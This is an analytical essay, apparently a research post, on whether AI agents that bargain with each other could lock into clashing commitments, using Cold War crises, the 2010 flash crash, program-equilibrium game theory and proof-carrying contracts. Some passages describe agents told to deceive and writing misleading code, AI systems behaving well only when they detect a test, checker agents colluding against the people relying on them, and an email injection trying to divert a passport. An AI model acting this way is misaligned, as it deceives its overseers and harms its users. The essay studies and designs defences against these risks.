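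Human psychology can also lead to conflict. Johnson notes that angry people take more risks than frightened ones, that the desire for revenge helps explain why leaders commit to retaliation that can no longer protect anything, and that leaders overestimate their control over events. Payne similarly observes that people gamble more when they are losing. A machine without these tendencies would lack some reasons to stop and some reasons to continue. Johnson also suggests that handing a threat over to a machine could make retreat easier. If the danger comes from something outside both leaders' control, the crisis is less of a test of their nerve, and they lose less status by stepping back.

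Automation might also make a crisis more stable. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the optimists' case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, which would give leaders more time to think. A system that guarantees retaliation might also remove the pressure to fire before an incoming strike lands. To support these benefits, Schwartz and Horowitz cite work co-written by Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons. They also cite other work of his on the danger that automated systems will fail or that people will trust them too much. An officer in Petrov's position who trusted the computer too much might believe a false alarm.

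Michael Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that pessimists often assume governments will act against their own interests. Leaders usually want to avoid limiting their own choices, and militaries want systems that work. He expects governments to take dangerous risks with automation mainly when they doubt that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

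Most of this debate concerns governments that put AI into their weapons, so only part of it applies to AI agents that bargain for themselves. Horowitz's reassurance depends on human leaders wanting to keep control, so it would not cover two agents whose owners had already delegated the decision. The point about better warning applies more closely, since an agent that accurately sees what the other side has done is less likely to react to a threat nobody made. The claim about fear applies most directly, because two bargaining agents are in the same position as Payne's two machines.

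### Today's systems may not be making commitments

All these arguments assume that an AI agent can commit itself in something like Schelling's sense. No one who makes them denies this, but one can infer a case against it from how current systems work and from experiments on them.

A language model that holds out for a high price is acting on a disposition that came from training, and it has usually not removed or penalised any of its other options. Its operator can often change its behaviour with a new instruction, so an opponent who meets a stubborn agent cannot be sure that it will stay stubborn. Payne told the Carnegie Council that arms control for AI faces a similar difficulty, because a military is only ever "one upload away" from making a human-controlled system autonomous, and outsiders would struggle to detect the change.

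Small changes in a model's situation can alter how hard it bargains. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2023 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive in a simple negotiation. It also cites a 2024 finding by Campedelli and colleagues that assigning roles to models, without telling them how to act, could lead to coercion or manipulation. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence of what can change a model's behaviour than of how much current models' behaviour would change. The survey noted in February 2025 that agents with the power to make commitments were not yet widespread.

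If this inference is right, lock-in should be less common than the nuclear analogy suggests, because an operator who sees a harmful stance developing can change it. But an agent that is stubborn by training may lack a restraint that Schelling's bargainers had. They hold back when there is a fair chance that the other side is already committed, and such an agent may never consider that chance.

Clifton describes an extreme version, an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its counterpart forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to. Clifton considers the extreme unlikely but thinks that milder versions would make every other cause of conflict worse. These milder versions could arise if training rewards agents for beating their opponents,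 since an agent can then improve its relative score by harming a rival more than it harms itself. An AI could also pick up the biases that make people quarrel.

The distinction between a disposition and a commitment may not last long, either. A reader of Leskelä's classification suggested that an agent could bind itself to using a particular neural network, for instance through a blockchain, and let others test how that network behaves. Any dispositions the network acquired in training would then work as commitments.

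### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to five differences between AI agents and governments, each of which could make lock-in either more or less likely.

| Difference | Why lock-in might be more likely | Why lock-in might be less likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Agents may bind themselves before either can learn what the other has done | Agents may confirm each other's commitments just as fast |
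| **Readable code** | Threats become easier to believe | Agents can prove their strength and their peaceful intentions |
| **Audiences** | Without voters to make a threat believable, agents may turn to devices that nobody can stop | An agent that nobody punishes for backing down is free to do so |
| **Fear** | Nothing may make an agent draw back from disaster | Anger, pride and revenge may not drive it on |
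| **Trained dispositions** | An agent may hold out without weighing the risk of a clash | An operator can retrain or redirect it |

The views also differ on the net effect, which depends on the size of each influence and on which abilities arrive first. AI agents that could inspect one another and build binding treaties before they could make irrevocable threats might well do better than governments. So far, the ability to make such threats has come first. The Soviet Union had its semi-automated retaliation system decades ago, while according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agents' ability to read each other's code had found no practical application by early 2025.

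## Speed: how much time there is to see the other side's commitment

Payne and Johnson worry that a crisis between machines would move too fast for anyone to reconsider, but machines that decide faster may also check each other's commitments faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted days and the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 lasted minutes. In both, the danger grew when people or programs had to act before they could find out what others were doing.

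### Slow decisions and slow messages in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis lasted from 16 October, when President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, to 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. The American government kept the discovery secret at first, which gave the president time to choose a response. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), his brother and closest adviser, Robert Kennedy, wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have carried "far greater risks". In *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (Christian Science Monitor, 2012), the political scientist Graham Allison reports that Robert Kennedy had no doubt that a choice made in the first 48 hours would have been an air strike on the missile sites, followed by an invasion. The Soviet commander in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons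 that the president did not know about, and Allison thinks the commander would almost certainly have used them.

Much of this comes from Robert Kennedy, who had a stake in how the crisis was remembered. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces a long-lived heroic picture of his role to his own memoir. But his papers also include a draft speech in which the president would have announced an air strike, so someone took that option seriously enough to draft the announcement.

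Having time helped again on 27 October, after a missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. By Robert Kennedy's account, nearly all the advisers wanted to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The president first asked for proof that the plane had not crashed by accident, and then decided to wait.

Slow messages, on the other hand, did harm. On 24 October John Kennedy read a letter from Khrushchev and concluded that Soviet ships were going to run the American blockade. Khrushchev had ordered them back before he sent the letter, and they turned round more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line (Unredacted, *Document Friday*, 2010). Reports from the Navy's surveillance planes took hours to reach Kennedy and his advisers (JFK: The Last Speech, *Cuban Missile Crisis*), so he could have responded to a challenge that Khrushchev had already dropped.

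Two days later Khrushchev wrote again and suggested a way out. A messenger took this letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the White House received it at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, according to the notes printed with Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. Allowing for the time difference, the delay was about eleven and a half hours. Barbara Maranzani, in a history of the Washington–Moscow hotline, puts it at more than twelve. Before the Americans had replied, Khrushchev published a second letter that raised the issue of American missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy proposed answering the first letter and ignoring the second, and the president's reply largely did so.

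By that evening there was much less time to decide. Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington needed a commitment by the next day, and a message that took twelve hours would have used up half of that time. The Soviet government knew diplomatic channels might be slow, as the CIA's *Message from Moscow* explains, and broadcast its acceptance by radio. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), John Kennedy replied to the broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me". Dobrynin (1962) reported that his instructions arrived an hour and a half after the radio announcement because of a delay at the telegraph station.

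The hotline, which came out of this experience, sped up messages between the two leaders without giving either less time to think. But faster messages were not a complete remedy. The Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an official American account, suggests that the leaders may have struggled to read each other's intentions partly because they exchanged so many messages.

### The flash crash of 2010

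The two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), produced the official account of the 2010 crash, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Gregg Berman, who led the inquiry at the SEC, added details in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). The crash started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

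| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investment firm starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Standing offers to buy are down to about 15,000 contracts, from about 100,000 that morning |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
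| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically stops trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices |

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When the high-frequency traders rapidly passed contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster, a feedback between programs that no one had planned.

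The five-second pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, according to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange. *SEC, CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' similar conclusion that a pause gives people time to rethink and algorithms time to reset. CME Group had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and a single event cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without it. But prices recovered because buyers came back, even though the big seller was still selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling as prices rose.

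The pause covered only the E-Mini. Individual shares had a separate crisis after 2:45, and some traded for a penny. Trading firms told Berman's investigators that they had withdrawn from the market because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or data errors. Many firms had their own automatic pauses, which started at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting.

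The crash is limited as evidence about threats because nobody in the market was threatening anyone. The selling program was rigid, but its owner gained nothing by letting others know that, whereas a trader making the kind of commitment Schelling describes would have wanted everyone to know. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, but nobody gains by stepping between two parties who have bound themselves to incompatible demands. And the pause worked because traders were free to change their minds when it ended. Two agents that had already bound themselves could wait through a pause of five seconds or five days and still collide. The crash is better evidence that automated systems can drive each other into a spiral within minutes, and that a very short pause may be enough to stop them if it comes before anything is final.

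### The ratio between deciding and checking

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda contains a simple example of how delay could cause commitments to clash. DiGiovanni supposes that two AIs are contesting a resource and that each can build a successor locked into demanding 60% of it. There is a delay between when one AI does this and when the other verifies it. If both act within that delay, their successors together demand 120%, though either AI might have settled for less if it had seen the other's move first.

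An illustrative model shows how the risk of a clash depends on timing. Suppose each agent commits at a random moment, at an average rate *r*, and needs a time *d* to verify that the other has committed. An agent that sees the other's commitment before making its own gives way. After the first agent commits, the second might still commit unknowingly for a time *d*. The chance that it does not commit in that time is e^(−*rd*), so the chance of a clash is 1 − e^(−*rd*).

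| | Average time before committing | Verification lag | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9.5% |
| Both ten times faster | 1 minute | 6 seconds | 9.5% |
| Only committing is faster | 1 minute | 1 minute | 63% |
| Only verifying is faster | 10 minutes | 6 seconds | 1% |

The risk of a clash depends on the lag in seeing the other side's commitment as a fraction of the time agents take to commit. Speeding everything up by the same factor leaves that fraction, and therefore the risk, unchanged.

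Rough numbers for 1962 fit the same pattern. If each government took six days on average to commit itself, and half a day to learn what the other had done, the chance of a clash would be 8%. That is close to the starting case in the table, even though everything happens hundreds of times more slowly. If the average time to decide fell to one day and messages were no faster, the chance would rise to 39%. Cutting the delay to an hour, as a radio broadcast might, would then lower it to 4%. Governments do not commit at random moments, so these figures do not estimate the real danger of war, but they help explain why the last weekend was so tense and why it made sense for Khrushchev to use the radio.

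In the 60% example, a 9.5% chance of a clash would not stop a calculating agent from committing. This assumes that a clash leaves both agents with nothing, that they split the resource evenly if neither commits, and that an agent which finds the other already committed takes the remaining 40%. Committing then gives an average of about 54% of the resource, and waiting gives about 49%. Committing is better until the chance of a clash reaches one in five, which in this model means a lag of about 22% of the average time before committing. The agents would be more cautious if a clash also destroyed things they already had.

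The speeds of verification and commitment may also affect each other, which the model ignores. When news travels fast, an agent that hesitates is more likely to find that the other side has already committed and that everyone knows it, which gives the agent a reason to commit sooner. Faster verification could therefore speed up commitment and lose part of its benefit.

### Which way AI moves the ratio

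AI will almost certainly shorten the time it takes to commit. In most organisations the slow step is getting people to agree, and an owner can skip it by giving an agent authority in advance. Receiving a message will also take almost no time, but verifying that it is true is harder. In the 60% example, the second AI has to confirm that the first AI's successor cannot accept less. How long that takes depends on whether the second AI can read and understand the successor's code.

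The 2010 inquiry illustrates how far checking can fall behind acting. Trading firms acted within milliseconds, but the SEC needed until mid-August to assemble the order records for shares, because every exchange kept them in its own format. Regulators had the records for the E-Mini, which trades on a single exchange, within a few weeks. Experienced people told Berman that nobody could reconstruct the whole market to the millisecond. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty for an AI agent, since checking one commitment is a much smaller job than reconstructing an afternoon's trading. But the faster access to the E-Mini records suggests that agents could verify commitments much faster if they all recorded them in one place.

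The ratio would be worst when people have to check commitments made by machines. If an agent takes a second on average to commit and a person needs ten minutes to confirm it, a clash is practically certain under the model. Commitments that require physical action, such as moving ships or building a factory, are safer in this respect because they take time to make and others can often watch the action as it happens.

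Fast verification also doesn't help agents that deliberately commit before finding out about each other, as in Kokotajlo's version of the race, because the lag lasts as long as they choose not to look. The model leaves out any effect a deadline might have on the choice itself, whether a person or a language model is choosing.

### A compulsory delay before commitments bind

In the 60% example, each AI could promise to drop its demand if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible one, but DiGiovanni doubts that this would be enough. An AI might reason that the other side will demand more if it knows the AI will back down. It would then prefer a commitment it can't back out of.

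A proposal called Boomerang tries to address this by giving every commitment a trial period. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system that records when each one arrives, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. Each commitment would become binding only after a fixed time, and its maker could withdraw it until then. The name comes from a version of the game of Chicken in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, but it flies back once and the driver can catch it.

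Suppose the trial period is one minute, and two drivers, Alice and then Bob, throw out their steering wheels one second apart, so neither sees the other do it in time. In an ordinary game they would crash and each would lose 100. Here both can see the problem well before either commitment binds. The rules let Bob, who committed second, make his final decision depend on Alice's, but not the other way round. Bob can therefore decide to withdraw if Alice does not, and Alice can safely stand firm. Bob then swerves into a hedge and loses 20, while Alice gains 10.

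With time to think, Alice and Bob can do better. If Bob agrees, a further rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a new commitment from him. Bob offers to stop, admit publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1, provided she stops too. Alice now gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob loses 1 instead of 20. In the model, any trial period longer than the verification lag gives both sides a chance to discover a clash before it becomes final.

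The trial period could start a new race. If agents could end it early, each would hurry to do so and become immovable first, so the proposal forbids this. Agents must also submit their final decisions in encrypted form and reveal them only after the deadline. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages the agent that made it from showing the other side that it will stand firm. But an agent that submits an encrypted decision immediately has probably decided not to withdraw, so agents might race to submit theirs. The proposal therefore makes them wait for part of the trial period before submitting anything. This is meant to leave only the race to publish first, at the very start.

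The proposal still rewards speed, because the winner of that race gets the better outcome, but it makes losing much less destructive. In the 60% example, the slower AI would withdraw its commitment and take 40%, whereas without the delay both might get nothing. This also partly answers DiGiovanni's worry about commitments that can be dropped, because the public record shows which side should give way, though it does not force that side to do so. Bob could refuse to withdraw in the hope that Alice will lose her nerve, or to build a reputation for ruthlessness that helps him against later opponents. An agent could also get around the encryption by announcing its decision and having a trusted go-between encrypt and submit it, so that the other side believes the announcement but cannot cancel the commitment.

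The author thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system, because an agent that can bind itself elsewhere, with no trial period, has an advantage over those that wait. The separate trading pauses of 2010 had a similar problem, since a firm that stopped trading could not make the others stop. The author suggests first signing up a handful of the most important players, before anyone is far enough ahead to prefer a world without the delay, and then having the members penalise commitments made outside the system.

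## Code that can be read and copied

How fast an agent can verify a commitment depends on what it can inspect. Governments in nuclear crises could photograph missile sites but could not read each other's intentions, and Fearon traced part of the risk of war to this limit. An AI agent runs on a program that another agent might, in principle, read. Game theorists have shown that if players could read each other's programs perfectly, this could make both their promises and their threats believable, but today's AI agents are far from perfectly readable.

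### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Player 1's result comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play once and cannot see each other's plans, both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

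Suppose each player writes a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 2 submits anything else, player 1's program defects and player 2 gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, so the pair is stable and is called a program equilibrium.

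Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by cooperating with a program that defects regardless. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if a pair of fixed actions is stable in the original game, it stays stable however much the programs can read.

Tennenholtz's program is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other copy defect against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but the list would cover only those its author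 had thought of.

Another approach is for each program to run the other and copy what it does. But then A runs B, which runs A, and the process never ends. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed having each program skip the simulation and cooperate a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after 100 steps on average, and every program further up the chain copies that cooperation.

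Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each one's move seems to depend on the other's. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds this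 proof and cooperates, and each player gets 3.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the result to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

The ability to read code also helps a program take advantage of others. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets a payoff of 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and offer a second program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

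### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Reading an opponent's strategy does not help much if the opponent also has secrets it cannot safely reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023, the published version of their 2022 result) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could let inspectors in to check its strength, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

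Suppose country 1 gains 10 from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 15 if it attacks the wrong place. A guess with even odds loses 2.5 on average, so country 1 will not attack without knowing where the weak point is. An inspection would reveal it, and country 1 would then attack and gain 10. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer and they go to war.

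With conditional disclosure, country 2 submits a program that examines country 1's program. It reveals country 2's secrets only if country 1's program will propose the agreed division and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise it reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. Each program has to determine what the other will do before it acts, so DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's method and have the programs disclose and cooperate unconditionally a small fraction of the time. A cheat can exploit this, but if the fraction is 1%, the cheat gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

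The theorem behind this says that any achievable outcome, fair or not, can be stable if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the other side punished it. In the $100 dispute where war is worth $30 to each side, that includes every division that gives each side at least $30. Two programs that can learn everything about each other still have to settle on one of these divisions.

### The same programs in Chicken

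Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that, outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs like theirs can turn a game into a bargaining problem without solving it. Chicken is a good example. With the same payoffs as for governments A and B, each player gets 0 if both yield and −10 if neither does. If only one yields, it gets −1 and the other gets +1.

Suppose a player submits a program that stands firm whatever it reads. Anyone who reads the code can see that nothing in it leads to yielding, so the commitment is credible without the player having to throw out a steering wheel. The best reply is a program that yields and gets −1 instead of −10, so the player who submitted the firm program wins.

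If both players submit this program, each gets −10. Each program can read all of the other's code, but neither program's move depends on what it reads. The players choose their programs before seeing each other's, and that choice is also a game of Chicken, since each wants to submit the firm program if the other submits a flexible one. Readable code can shorten the verification lag for an existing program, but it doesn't let a player see what the other will write.

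Transparency also makes a stable truce possible. Suppose both players submit a version of Tennenholtz's program that yields to an identical program and stands firm against any other. Both yield and get 0. A player who switches to a different program faces an opponent that stands firm, and gets −1 at best. In ordinary Chicken the truce would not be stable, because either player could gain 1 by standing firm. But the truce depends on the threat to stand firm against a different program. If a stray comment makes the two programs differ, both stand firm and each player loses 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the same accident would only reduce each player's payoff from 3 to 1.

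Proof-based programs avoid that accident but can have others. Duclaux and colleagues study two of them in games where programs cooperate or defect. The proofs don't refer to payoffs, so the results carry over to Chicken if yielding replaces cooperating and standing firm replaces defecting. In Chicken, the wary program, a version of FairBot, stands firm unless it can prove that its opponent will yield. The trusting program yields unless it can prove that its opponent will stand firm. The table gives the outcomes when the programs can search for long enough proofs.

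| | Opponent is wary | Opponent is trusting | Opponent always stands firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wary** | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Trusting** | −1, +1 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Two wary programs both yield, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. Two trusting programs crash, because the argument also works in reverse. If there were a proof that both stand firm, each would find it and stand firm, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. They crash even though they follow a version of a sensible-sounding rule, "yield unless the other side is bullying." When a wary program meets a trusting one, the wary program wins, a result that was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it.

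Both programs also crash into an opponent that always stands firm. Resisting exploitation raises a program's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where refusing to cooperate with a defector gets the program 1 instead of 0. In Chicken it lowers the payoff, because refusing to yield to a firm opponent gets it −10 instead of −1. Success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore weak evidence that readable agents would avoid ruinous commitments.

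### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, researchers wrote nearly all the programs in this field so they could prove theorems about them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read and write such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

The researchers first tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. They took 239 programs from a library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers had removed comments and informative class names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, o4-mini still got 84% right. The models were less accurate on programs that involved chance.

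An error rate of 12% would matter in Chicken. Suppose half of all opponents will stand firm, and an agent predicts any opponent's choice correctly 88% of the time. When it predicts that an opponent will yield, it is wrong 12% of the time. Standing firm is worthwhile only if that risk is below 10%, so the agent should yield even when it predicts that its opponent will yield. Models have become much better at reading code since 2025, but if the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, the tolerable error rate would fall to 0.1%.

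Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. The researchers told one kind of agent to maximise its score, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a third to use deception where it helped. In each round, an agent saw its opponent's previous program, described a strategy in words and then wrote it in Python. When the new programs ran, each could also read the other's code. A match lasted ten rounds, and each pairing played ten matches.

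The experiments used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents, even though they tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead. All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' earlier programs. GPT-4o classified the code as exploitation, defence or deception, so those labels depend on one model's interpretation of another's code.

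The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents found that an opponent's record gave them enough information, and the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

The researchers also used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the starting mix determined which kind won.

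The experiments show that language models can play these games but provide little evidence about lock-in. The agents could rewrite their programs after every round, and neither game has a penalty for a clash like the one in Chicken. An agent that relies on its opponent's record also has no record to use in a single encounter with very high stakes.

### How to know that the code is real

The theory assumes that the code a player shows is the code that runs. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an obstacle to using their method. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can each swap their program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. They prove that, if nobody randomises, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game, as though neither player could read the other's code. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma go back to defecting, and in Chicken, showing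 a program that never yields is no more believable than saying that you won't yield.

Special hardware offers a partial solution. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. The chip gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which code is running inside, which is called remote attestation. Running inside the sealed area slows a language model by at most about 7% on recent Nvidia chips. However, researchers have extracted secrets from these areas by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. Attestation also covers only what is inside the sealed area, so it cannot establish that this program controls the weapon or bank account in question, or that the owner has no other program that can overrule it.

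Knowing which program is running may not reveal what it will do. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and attestation can confirm which weights are running without explaining how they produce that behaviour. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that other agents cannot make sense of such weights, and propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code for language models to interpret. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a foraging task. But a written strategy binds the model that wrote it only if the model cannot later replace or ignore it. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a network may contain commitments that nobody wrote down, and that separately trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

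Tennenholtz's brittle program suits opaque networks better than FairBot does, because two agents can check that their weights match without understanding what the weights do. The check would also have to cover each agent's instructions and memory, since these affect what it does too. Even then, the same model can give inconsistent answers to the same question.

### Copies, backups and tests

A government has only one head of state to bind, but an AI agent's owner may have many copies of the agent. If one copy commits itself by changing its own code, the owner can restore a backup from the day before, start a second copy that never made the change, or release a new version. These options give the owner a way out of a harmful commitment, making lock-in less likely. They also give an opponent who knows about the backups a reason to doubt the commitment, whether it is a threat or a promise. To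 make the commitment believable, the owner would have to prove that no other copy exists that can act, which is hard to do. Schlegel and Sun raise a related problem about promises to forget, which an agent can break by keeping a hidden copy.

Copying is more useful for sharing secrets. Clifton proposed inspection by copies, and DiGiovanni and Clifton add a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the two sides have not agreed to disclose. Schlegel and Sun show that enforced forgetting could also change how agents bargain. In some negotiations, a party delays a deal because giving in now would damage its reputation for toughness. If it can rely on the other side to forget past offers, it has no such reputation to protect.

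An agent could also test an opponent by running a copy of it. If the copy yields in all of 29 separate tests, an observer can be 95% confident that the chance that it stands firm is below one in ten, the threshold in Chicken with a loss of 10. With a loss of 1,000, the copy would have to yield in every one of about 3,000 tests to give the same confidence that the chance is below the threshold.

These numbers depend on the copy behaving the same way in a test as in a real dispute. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player who knows which situations the other side tests can behave well in those and differently elsewhere. Tests deter this only if the agent cannot distinguish them from real disputes. Duclaux and colleagues connect the problem to evaluation awareness, the tendency of some AI systems to recognise when they are being tested. DiGiovanni and Clifton had to guard against the same problem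 in their theory. Their programs get no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Real agents may have many clues, since a dispute with enormous stakes is likely to look different from the thousands of rehearsals before it.

Developers may also prefer that agents not read each other too well. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry that AI agents meant to check one another's work might collude instead. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation, which among agents checking one another would mean more collusion against the people relying on the checks.

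### Binding actions without reading the agent

Most of these obstacles arise from trying to establish what an agent intends. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes controlling what the agent can do without reading the agent itself. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which is its only route to the outside world. The Airlock also holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents. Its software is open, and both parties use remote attestation to confirm that they are dealing with the genuine program.

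Before each action, the agent must submit a proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock itself determines what must be proved from the contract, a description of everything the action could cause, and what the agent can see. It carries out the action only after checking that the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the agent does the difficult work and the trusted program can stay simple.

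The paper's main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Both parties agree in advance on the AI model that gives the ratings. The Airlock holds €300 for the agency and refunds it if the visa is refused or 30 days pass.

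In the sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books a hotel rated 8. Later it reads an email in which an attacker tells it to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to detect either the agency's conflict of interest or the attack. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

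Under seven assumptions, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. A computer has checked the proofs.

| What the parties must trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The descriptions of possible actions are complete | A payment service adds a fee that its description leaves out |
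| The Airlock keeps to the contract while the agent is thinking | A deadline passes and nothing happens |
| The Airlock runs as written | Someone changes an address after the check |
| Its records match the world | The records show a room that the hotel has cancelled |
| The terms capture what the parties want | The flight and hotel are for different dates |
| The agent has no other way to act | It sends the passport through a hidden connection |

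This approach avoids several of the earlier obstacles. Nobody has to interpret the agent's weights or test whether it behaves differently when watched. A backup copy outside the Airlock cannot spend money that the Airlock holds. The true-copy problem remains, but only for one small open program instead of every agent, and attacks on sealed hardware would still matter. The proposal has not yet been shown to work in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues list what an evaluation should measure, including whether agents can find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost.

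### Whether the Airlock could enforce a threat

Citing *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that credible commitments can make threats more credible. They suggest that some contracts might need special approval. How well the Airlock could enforce a threat depends on whether the threat is to refuse something or to do something.

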